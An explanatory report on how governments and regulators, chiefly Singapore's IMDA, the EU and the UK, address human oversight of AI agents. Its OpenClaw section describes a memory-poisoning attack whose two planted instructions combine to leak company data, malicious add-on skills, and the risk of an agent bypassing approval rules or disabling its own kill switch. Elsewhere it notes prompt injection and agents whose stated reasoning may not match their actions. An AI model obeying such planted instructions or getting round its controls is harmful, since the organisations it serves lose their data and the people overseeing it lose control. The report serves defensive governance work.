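# Government and Regulator Guidance on Agentic AI, 2024 to 2026

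## AI agents and the oversight rules that came before them

An AI agent is software that uses software tools to plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal a person has set. Most agents that companies now deploy run on a large language model, a type of AI that learns from large amounts of text and responds to instructions in ordinary language. These agents write code, handle customer complaints and carry out office procedures such as updating a database or making a payment. Agentic AI means systems made of one or more agents.

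In 2025 and 2026, several governments and regulators published texts written specifically for AI agents. Most deal at length with human oversight, the arrangements that let people understand, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Laws and frameworks on automated decisions had already set out several ways of keeping a person in charge, and the newer texts are easiest to understand by comparing them with those earlier approaches.

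### From recommending a refund to paying it

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken. A chatbot can only explain the shop's refund policy. A decision-support tool compares the complaint with the order and recommends a refund to an employee, who decides and makes the payment. An agent looks up the order, judges the complaint and sends the refund itself, and it may also update the stock record and email the customer. A wrong recommendation costs the shop nothing unless the employee acts on it. If the agent makes the same mistake, it sends the money and may repeat the error in the stock record and the email.

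The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports that organisations already use agents in customer service, where an agent may search several customer-management systems to check whether a complaint is valid. It lists refunds among the tasks these agents could take over in future.

Official definitions of an agent vary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus, and describes the features agents have in common. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, to pursue a goal that the user defines. The ICO defines agents by their tools. It considers a language model agentic when developers connect it to databases, memory, operating systems and other means of affecting the world. It therefore excludes the many chatbots that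 companies market as "AI agents" but that have no external tools, so a product's label doesn't reliably show whether this guidance covers it.

Both authorities also point out that software agents are older than language models. A program that reorders stock when a shelf runs low is an agent in the traditional sense, but it follows a fixed path. An agent built on a language model can generate its own plan and adapt it. This makes it useful in situations its developers did not foresee, but also makes its actions harder to predict. The ICO warns that working out why such a system acted as it did may take an intensive search through logs.

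A simple agent has a model, instructions, memory and tools. In the refund case, the model reads the complaint and chooses the next step. The instructions, written in ordinary language, set the agent's role and limits, such as refunding only orders less than thirty days old. Memory holds earlier messages and anything else the agent needs to carry over between steps. Tools are functions the model can call, here a search of the order database and a connection to the payment system. IMDA adds planning, which is the model's ability to set out a series of steps, and protocols, which are standard ways for agents to communicate with tools and with each other. The current version of IMDA's guidance also lists controls and logging as core components.

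A system-level limit, which software outside the model enforces, is more reliable than a limit written in the model's instructions. An instruction that forbids refunds above £50 may fail because the model misreads it or a customer persuades the model to ignore it. If the payment tool itself rejects any refund above £50, the limit holds whatever the model produces.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. An agent may be confined to a sealed test environment, limited to the organisation's own systems, or able to use outside services, and in each case it may have permission only to read or also to make changes. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to pursue its goal. It depends on how detailed the instructions are and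 how closely a person is involved, from approving every action to merely observing.

An agent's action-space and its autonomy can vary independently. A refund agent that can only read order records but decides for itself how to investigate complaints has a small action-space and considerable autonomy. If it could pay out any sum but had to follow a fixed script and wait for an employee before each payment, it would have a large action-space and little autonomy. An organisation can therefore make an agent safer by removing a tool, which reduces its action-space, or by adding an approval checkpoint, where the agent must wait for a human to approve before continuing, which reduces its autonomy. The two measures have different drawbacks. Removing tools works less well for agents that operate a computer and browser as a person would, by scrolling, clicking and typing, because their main tool gives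 them access to nearly everything a human user could reach.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK replacement

The oldest of the three baseline models comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which is binding law across the Union. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

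The right under Article 22 applies only when software makes the decision alone and the effect is serious enough. It does not cover a refund decision made by an employee who weighs the complaint, even if software recommended the outcome. A refused loan could be serious enough to qualify, but a refused refund on a kettle would hardly be.

Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may make a solely automated decision this significant if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Such decisions may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial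 public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case.

The GDPR provides for human oversight both before and after a decision. Article 22 does not apply if a person takes part before the decision is made. When an exception allows a solely automated decision, the remedy is for a person to step in afterwards. The article does not define how much a human has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

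In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament did not yet have a position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), and negotiations cannot start without one. Until the two sides agree on a final text, Article 22 remains as the EU adopted it in 2016.

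The UK has already gone further. It kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The section has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox of the law firm TLT describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

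Unlike the EU text, Article 22A defines a solely automated decision, as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. An employee clicking "approve" on every recommendation without reading it would probably not count as meaningful involvement. The statute does not specify what "meaningful" requires in practice, but Article 22D lets the Secretary of State settle the question for particular cases through regulations, which need Parliament's approval.

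Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, and it bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on the new legal basis in Article 6(1)(ea). For other personal data, organisations may automate significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Much of the protection therefore applies after the decision, at the request of the person affected.

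Under the same section of the Act, police and other law-enforcement bodies may leave out the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as *entirely* automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An opportunity that nobody uses would therefore keep a decision from counting as entirely automated, though it would not meet the requirement of meaningful involvement that applies to an ordinary company.

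### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Whereas data-protection law focuses on the person affected by a decision, the EU's AI Act focuses on the AI system and requires those who build it to make oversight possible. This requirement, in Article 14, applies only to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for uses such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI inside certain regulated products. Software that ranks job applicants is one example, but a shop's refund agent would normally fall outside the category.

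The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, gives the current wording. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. The provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

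Article 14 then lists five abilities that the system must give to the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understanding and monitoring.** Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor its operation for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A recruiter should know, for instance, if the ranking software copes badly with career breaks.
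- **Awareness of automation bias.** This is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. The legislators single out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions.
- **Correct interpretation.** The recruiter needs to know whether a score of 80 is a probability of success or a position relative to other applicants, and may need interpretation tools to find out.
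- **Refusal and override.** In any particular situation, the overseer must be able to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- **Interruption.** The overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to rest in a safe state.

The requirement of a safe state matters because stopping a system can itself cause harm. A machine that stops halfway through a physical movement may be more dangerous than one that finishes it, though halting a ranking program halfway through a list does little harm.

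Article 14 requires that people be *able* to intervene, but it does not impose a general duty to have a human in the loop, meaning a person who must act before the system's decision or action takes effect. It goes further only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, where the deployer may not act or decide based on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

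Article 14 is law, but nobody has to comply with it yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, until a separate amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. A client note from the law firm Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), records that this law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus proposal on the GDPR has not completed the legislative process. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. The earlier date covers stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The ranking software in the example would therefore come under Article 14 in December 2027.

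### Singapore's 2020 framework

Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is voluntary. It is the second edition of a text that the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) first released in January 2019. The framework gives organisations a method for deciding how much human involvement a use of AI needs, and covers both AI that decides by itself and AI that assists a human decision-maker.

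The method distinguishes three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the AI provides only recommendations or input, and no decision takes effect unless a person acts to approve it. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses but makes the final diagnosis. PDPC adds that the system has to give the doctor enough information to decide, such as the factors it used and their weight.

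With a human over the loop, the person supervises and can take control when something unexpected happens. PDPC gives the example of a navigation system that plans a route while the driver adjusts it for traffic. This is a mild case, since the driver is still steering the car. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human oversight or any option to override it, as when a shopping site automatically suggests products.

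PDPC proposes choosing among the three with a matrix that rates both the probability and the severity of harm as low or high. What counts as harm depends on the setting, and a wrong diagnosis at a hospital is more serious than a poor suggestion at a clothing shop. In the worked example, an online shop wants to automate its food recommendations. A bad suggestion does little damage because customers still decide what to buy, so the assessment points to no human intervention, with regular review. PDPC calls this a simple illustration and suggests that organisations test the method on harder dilemmas.

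Its company cases illustrate the trade-offs. Grab, a ride-hailing firm, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. No human could review them all, and a poor allocation seldom endangers anyone, so Grab left people out of the loop but still reviewed the model's performance. Suade Labs, which sells software for regulatory reporting, kept a human in the loop because a wrong recommendation could leave a client in breach of financial rules. It chose supervision for tuning the same product because clients differ in which kinds of error they would rather tolerate.

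A footnote to the matrix adds considerations that also apply to the refund case, including how reversible the harm is, whether people can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. PDPC considers human involvement unfeasible in high-speed trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. For safety-critical systems, it advises that a person should be able to take control, or that the system should shut down safely where human control is impossible. By this reasoning, a shop might let software pay small refunds on its own but require an employee for large ones, particularly if the shop cannot easily recover a mistaken payment.

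All three models provide for oversight of a decision or an output. How well that suits software that takes many actions in sequence is a separate question.

### Law, guidance and early thinking

Official texts also differ in legal force. The GDPR, the UK Act and the AI Act are binding law, and authorities can enforce them once they apply. Regulator guidance sets out how an authority reads the law and what it regards as good practice, but it creates no new legal duties. Guidance can also lag behind the law it explains. A guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, refers to the AI Act as of June 2024, before the postponement. In the UK, the ICO is developing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, and in March 2026 it opened a consultation on updated guidance to go with the new Articles 22A to 22D, as Erskine-Fox notes.

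Organisations can choose whether to follow a voluntary framework. PDPC says that following its recommendations does not excuse anyone from existing laws, though it can help an organisation demonstrate responsible practice. Exploratory reports place even fewer expectations on organisations. The ICO describes its Tech Futures report on agentic AI as early thinking and "not guidance or formal regulatory expectations". The report's suggestions may indicate the regulator's future direction, but companies cannot breach them. Consultation drafts differ from all of these because their wording may still change.

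This matters for agents because many of the texts that name them are of the weaker kinds. The ICO committed to examining agentic AI in a June 2025 strategy, and the Tech Futures report followed. In Singapore, IMDA based its description of an agent's parts partly on a framework from the government technology agency GovTech and a draft security addendum from the Cyber Security Agency (CSA). Spain's data-protection authority published guidance on agents in 2026, and six national cyber security agencies jointly published theirs the same year. The table lists these texts, some with approximate dates.

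| Date | Issuer | Text | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | ICO | *Preventing harm, promoting trust* | Strategy with a commitment to study agents |
| After July 2025 | ICO | Tech Futures report on agentic AI | Exploratory report |
| By June 2026 | GovTech Singapore | *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* | Government framework |
| By June 2026 | CSA Singapore | *Draft Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* | Consultation draft |
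| 2026 | Spain's data-protection authority | Guidance on agentic AI and data protection | Regulator guidance |
| 2026 | Six national cyber security agencies | Joint guidance on agentic AI | Security guidance |
| 20 May 2026, updated 5 June 2026 | IMDA | *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, version 1.5 | Voluntary framework |

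## Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The World Economic Forum had published a similar framework in November 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026), so Singapore's was at most the first from a government.

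The framework is guidance, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as nonbinding and voluntary. IMDA wrote it for organisations that build their own agents or buy them, and presents it as an extension of Singapore's 2020 framework.

Version 1.5 followed on 20 May 2026, after more than 60 companies commented on version 1.0. IMDA added material on risks that arise when several agents interact, new factors for assessing risk, a comparison of types of control, and advice on managing changes to a system. It also expanded the measures against automation bias, proposing that organisations monitor how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. Most of the additions are case studies, and an update on 5 June added another from the pharmaceutical company MSD.

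Both versions divide the advice into four "dimensions". The first covers assessing an agent's risks and limiting them in advance, and the second covers keeping people accountable for what the agent does. The third covers technical controls, and the fourth covers the responsibilities of the people who use agents. IMDA expects organisations to return to the earlier dimensions when necessary, so that an anomaly in live use leads to a new risk assessment and perhaps tighter limits.

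### Why constant supervision is not the answer

IMDA starts from the premise that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. Suppose the online shop's refund agent handles 2,000 complaints a day and takes five actions on each. At thirty seconds per action, checking one day's work would take more than 83 hours, so the shop would need over ten full-time reviewers.

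Agents also act so quickly that oversight mechanisms may not detect an unauthorised action before it causes harm. Adding human approvals can reduce the scrutiny each request gets, because people who must approve a constant stream of requests become prone to automation bias and alert fatigue.

Reviewing only some steps is also risky, because mistakes can grow as an agent works. In IMDA's example, a supply-chain agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little stock. A manager who sees only the final purchase order may have no reason to doubt the figure behind it. The framework therefore combines approval at selected points with limits on the agent, checks on the reviewers and automated monitoring.

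### Assessing the risk

The first dimension starts with deciding whether a task suits an agent, since software that follows fixed rules may do some jobs better. IMDA treats risk as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is, and lists factors that affect each.

| Factor | What it affects | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of use | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
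| Sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database with a few fixed tools | Changing data, or operating a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| External systems | Impact and likelihood | An internal knowledge base | Outside services and the open web |
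| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracting action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | An agent built and run in-house | A vendor's agent with limited transparency |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents handing work to each other |

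Under the framework, access to external systems raises the potential impact of harm because the agent can leak data to outsiders or overload their systems with requests. It also raises the likelihood of harm because it exposes the agent to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

Changing a record back is not always enough to reverse an agent's action. IMDA notes that an action may be hard to undo if it triggers further obligations, as when an agent enters into a contract. A shop can correct its own stock record, but it may struggle to recover a mistaken refund from a customer.

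The 2026 list of factors has no weights or thresholds. PDPC's 2020 matrix linked risk ratings to degrees of human involvement, but organisations using the 2026 factors must make that connection themselves.

### Four levels of human involvement

For the degree of involvement, IMDA sets out four levels and refers readers to work by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
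- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before it writes to a database or makes a payment. The person can also pause it or take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures. Deleting a database would qualify, as would a payment above a set amount.
- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent completes the task without approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

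At the "collaborate" level, an employee in the shop would approve every refund but not every database search. At the "human approves" level, the agent would pay small refunds by itself and ask about large ones. These levels describe how often a person steps into a sequence of actions, whereas the 2020 categories of human in the loop, over the loop and out of the loop describe a person's relation to one decision. The newer levels are closer to the choice a company deploying an agent has to make.

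### Limiting what the agent can do

Once an organisation has chosen a use for an agent, IMDA advises it to limit the agent's tools, its autonomy and the damage it could do. The agent should get only the access its task needs, a security principle called least privilege. For example, a coding assistant that already has up-to-date software documentation may not need a general web search tool. The organisation can make the agent follow a standard procedure for routine work. It can contain malfunctions by running the agent in a closed environment with limited network access, and by preparing a way to take it offline.

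IMDA prefers system-level limits to instructions in a prompt, especially for higher-risk actions. For example, if an agent has to follow steps in a set order, developers should build that order into the workflow. An organisation can define a system-level limit once and enforce it everywhere, while safeguards in prompts tend to vary between users.

Fixed rules cannot cover every case. Harmful content, for example, takes many forms, so a second model that detects it may work better than a list of banned words. IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

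Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, applies system-level limits to the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs any that it does not allow. The agent receives only reference codes, never salaries or bank details, so an attacker cannot trick it into revealing them. An error that stays within the caps could still go through.

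Limits like these require the organisation to know which agent is acting and for whom. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, linking that identity to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and keeping a central register. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have gaps. Most are designed for a single person with fixed permissions, and they work poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions or creates other agents to help it.

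Some risk will remain after all this. The organisation decides whether that risk is tolerable, and the framework sets no external test.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. The agent reads every internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. According to IMDA, Dayos used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

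| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical requests | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms; no engineer takes part |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve |
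| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos saves its engineers' attention for the tickets where a mistake would matter. For Tier 1, a designated reviewer audits a sample of tickets biweekly, using the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence score. Tier 2 actions go through an approval checkpoint. The agent cannot take Tier 3 actions, though Dayos says it will reconsider some of them as safeguards improve.

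Dayos argues that Tier 1 errors do no lasting damage because every action in the tier is reversible. That is convincing for a status inquiry but less so for an access request. If the agent grants access by mistake, someone may read a confidential file before an administrator withdraws the access, and that disclosure cannot be reversed.

The tiers also depend on the agent classifying each ticket correctly. If it treats a Tier 2 request as a password reset, no engineer sees the ticket before the agent acts. The audit is meant to catch such mistakes, but it happens later and covers only a sample. It also relies on the agent's own account of its reasoning, and IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that such accounts may not faithfully explain what an agent did.

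Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. It does not report an error rate or how often engineers rejected the agent's proposals. The case is therefore a useful example of how to sort work by risk, but it does not show that doing so prevents harm.

### Who is accountable

The second dimension starts with responsibility inside the organisation. In IMDA's illustration, senior leaders set the goals and permitted uses of agents, and product teams design, test and monitor them. Security teams set baseline safeguards and regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses. Employees who use the agent follow the usage policies, attend training and report faults.

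An organisation that buys an agent from a vendor keeps this responsibility. IMDA advises organisations to cover security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to ask for technical features such as logs of the agent's tool calls. If the vendor can't provide them, IMDA says the organisation should look for another product or restrict the agent, for example by blocking its access to sensitive data.

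### Designing an approval that means something

IMDA then turns to the approval checkpoints. It suggests four kinds of action that should wait for a person:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create legal liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
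- **Unusual behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Actions the user has singled out**, such as purchases above an amount the user has chosen.

An organisation can list most of these in advance and attach the checkpoint to the relevant tool. A checkpoint for unusual behaviour, however, depends on how well monitoring software recognises that behaviour while the agent is working.

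The framework leaves organisations to decide which payments need human approval. It lists payments among the irreversible actions, which suggests that someone should approve every refund. But for the level "agent operates, human approves", IMDA gives the example of approval only for payments above a set amount. A shop using that level has to choose the amount, and the framework offers no method for doing so beyond the general risk factors.

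The request that the reviewer sees should be short and clear, and IMDA advises against sending long logs or raw data. It should also make the risk plain, perhaps with a confidence score. For a refund, it might state the amount, the reason and that the same customer has claimed twice this month.

The reviewer's response should suit the action. A yes or no is enough for access to a database. For a complex plan, letting the reviewer edit the plan before the agent starts may be more productive. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the reviewer to write a justification before approving or rejecting, which slows the reviewer down and makes it harder to respond without thinking.

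Reviewers need training in common agent failures, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on an outdated policy. They also need enough expertise to judge the work. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the engineering knowledge to tell whether the code is robust. X0PA, a recruitment software company, trains its users to recognise specific weaknesses, such as an agent misreading an unconventional career path.

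### Checking the reviewers

IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, based on two measures, because even trained reviewers grow tired or too trusting. The override rate is the share of an agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject or change. If employees review 400 proposed refunds, reject six and change two, the rate is 2%. The response time is how long a reviewer spends on each request.

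A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving without thinking, although an agent that is usually right would produce one too. A short response time may indicate automation bias or fatigue. IMDA sets no threshold for either measure. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, which might reveal one employee who approves everything on an otherwise careful team.

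Automated monitoring supplements human reviewers. Software can raise an alert when an agent attempts unauthorised access or repeatedly fails to call a tool, and statistical methods or other agents can check for unusual patterns. IMDA advises deciding beforehand what each alert should trigger. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might halt the agent until a person has looked at it. If an agent malfunctions catastrophically, the organisation may have to shut it down and switch to a fallback.

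Finally, IMDA recommends a fail-safe default for when the approval process breaks down. The system should refuse an action if no supervisor is reachable or no approval policy covers it. A customer who requests a refund at the weekend might then have to wait until Monday, but the agent could not treat an unanswered request as permission.

### Graded permissions in CodeBuddy

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, uses graded permissions in CodeBuddy, an agent that plans, writes, tests and deploys software. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy can read files and list directories without approval. It needs approval to edit files, and that approval expires at the end of the session. It also needs approval for network requests and shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). Approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command. Separate rules determine whether each use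 of an external tool is allowed, refused or referred to the user, and there is a further check when the user first connects to a new tool server.

Permanent approval for shell commands is a surprising choice, since a shell command can do far more damage than an edit to one file. Tencent compensates with monitoring. For example, if a developer has permanently approved a command that fetches documentation from a website, and a later command begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. The developer sees fewer requests but depends on the software to detect when a familiar command has changed.

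Users and organisations can also adjust the default permissions for each project. An internal documentation site may justify looser settings than a project with access to passwords or live systems. This reduces alert fatigue, but a user tired of approval requests may be able to turn some of them off.

When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains in plain language what the command would do. For a database backup, it explains where the copy will go and that the original will not change. This probably helps, because few people can read such commands fluently. But many users will rely on the explanation when they approve a command, and will have little protection if it doesn't match the command.

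### What IMDA advises against: the OpenClaw case

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that works as a personal assistant through chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack. It began as a hobby project and spread quickly after its release in November 2025. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), published on 14 May, applies the framework's four dimensions to the agent, drawing on the experience of government agencies and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

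The case study lists serious weaknesses in OpenClaw. By late April 2026, a public database had recorded more than 400 related vulnerabilities, over 100 of them rated high and more than ten critical. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, OpenClaw can open any file the user can. In a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone present. By mid-February, Koi Security had found 824 malicious "skills", add-ons that let OpenClaw do new tasks, on a public marketplace.

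IMDA also describes how an attacker could plant two instructions in the agent's long-term memory. One tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares financial reports, and the other tells it to send any such collection to an external backup. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they leak the company's data the next time someone asks for a report. A reviewer who saw only one of them might well approve it, so the case study's advice to route all outgoing connections through a checkpoint that the agent does not control offers better protection here.

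IMDA tells organisations to avoid running the open-source version in mission-critical systems, and individuals not to use it for financial transactions. It also advises against installing the software on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data, or giving it administrator privileges or unrestricted access to files and applications. Several agents with narrow roles are safer than one "all-powerful" agent, because an attacker who takes over the calendar agent does not also control the coding agent. Users should avoid leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, particularly if it can execute commands or access accounts.

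IMDA wants system-level controls to enforce human approval wherever possible for high-stakes actions, such as financial transactions and the deletion of critical data, because an instruction to ask first may be "bypassed or 'forgotten'" by the agent. The kill switch (the mechanism for stopping the agent), the logs and the rules on outgoing connections should run on separate infrastructure that the agent cannot reach or modify, so that it cannot, for example, disable its own kill switch.

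Organisations should then test whether the controls work. In one test from the case study, a tester asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder". It should pause, show what it plans to delete and wait for approval. Testers should also check what it does when a person refuses approval, and try actions that the restrictions should block.

IMDA does not tell people to avoid OpenClaw. It acknowledges that a personal assistant is useful largely because it has broad access, so making it safer also makes it less useful. It asks users to accept the risk of broad access deliberately rather than by overlooking a default setting. The trade publication MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026) interprets the case study as a signal of emerging regulatory expectations, though for now it remains advice.

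### Testing, rollout and users

The third dimension covers technical work over an agent's lifetime. IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow before launch, not only the final output. This includes checking whether the agent uses the right tools and asks for approval when it should. Developers should repeat the tests because the same agent can behave differently from one run to the next. They should also test agents together. A customer-service agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly may clash with one designed to block large refunds, even if each works well alone.

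Google and three Singapore agencies tested computer-use agents. In one trial, an agent helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it treated everything it had received as required. In another trial, testers hid malicious instructions in a chatbot's replies, and the agent sometimes followed them to arbitrary web addresses. The testers traced the first problem by reading the agent's logged reasoning, which can evidently help find faults even if it doesn't reliably explain the agent's behavior.

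IMDA advises rolling agents out gradually after testing. GovTech, the government technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025, at first only for its own staff, on lower-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers. It later let users run some commands in a closed environment without constant approval requests, to reduce the mental load on approvers. The agency found it more practical to contain some actions than to have someone check each one, which fits the framework's premise.

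Small changes can have large effects in a complex system, so IMDA also wants organisations to define which changes trigger a review. Rewording a prompt may need only a light check, while replacing the model or giving the agent more autonomy may need a full one.

The fourth dimension concerns the people who use agents. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents need training. IMDA warns that when agents take over entry-level tasks, new staff may never learn the basics, and an organisation may have nobody who can do a critical job by hand when the agent fails. Losing these skills would also weaken oversight, because reviewers need domain expertise to judge what an agent proposes.

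### The companion texts from CSA and GovTech

IMDA leaves much of the technical detail to two other Singapore texts. The Cyber Security Agency's addendum on securing agentic AI supplements its general 2024 guidelines on AI security. The agency released the draft addendum on 22 October 2025 and took comments until the end of December (CSA, 2025).

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that CSA announced the final version of the addendum on 17 June 2026 and that its measures are voluntary. The opening line of CSA's web page, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), still describes a release "for public consultation", but further down the page refers to the consultation as over. IMDA's framework cites the draft because the framework's latest update came out twelve days before the final addendum.

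CSA's addendum concentrates on attackers, while IMDA covers governance as a whole. CSA asks organisations to map an agent's workflow and find where someone could exploit it, then offers controls for each stage of development. Its worked examples include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection. IMDA refers readers to the addendum for taint tracing, a method of following untrusted data through a system. In the refund case, this would mean tracing a customer's message from the inbox to the model and then to the payment tool, to see whether a stranger's text could influence a payment.

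GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework addresses how an organisation with many agents can assess them all. Assessing every deployment and every change in detail "does not scale", according to GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework*. GovTech says its Responsible AI team developed ARC with feedback from the digital ministry and CSA.

Under GovTech Singapore's ARC framework, organisations analyse agents by their capabilities, such as executing code or changing an agent's permissions. Some risks and controls form a baseline, and others apply only to agents with a particular capability. An organisation can therefore link a set of controls to code execution once and reuse it for every agent that runs code. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), the paper that introduces ARC, argues that systems with more capabilities are riskier and need stricter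 controls, while low-risk systems can have lighter controls. It also argues that people without technical training find capabilities easier to understand than technical components, which matters if managers as well as engineers are to decide how much supervision an agent needs.

### Criticism and reception

Early public reactions were favourable. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) quotes representatives of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and the AI assurance company Resaro. All three appear in the framework's acknowledgements, so their approval is not independent evidence of its quality.

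*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), an academic assessment, contrasts the framework's structure with that of the EU's AI Act. The Act sorts AI by level of risk, whereas IMDA lists types of harm: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. IMDA's approach can accommodate new uses without an amendment, but under it no use automatically requires stricter oversight, and two companies could assess the same recruitment agent differently.

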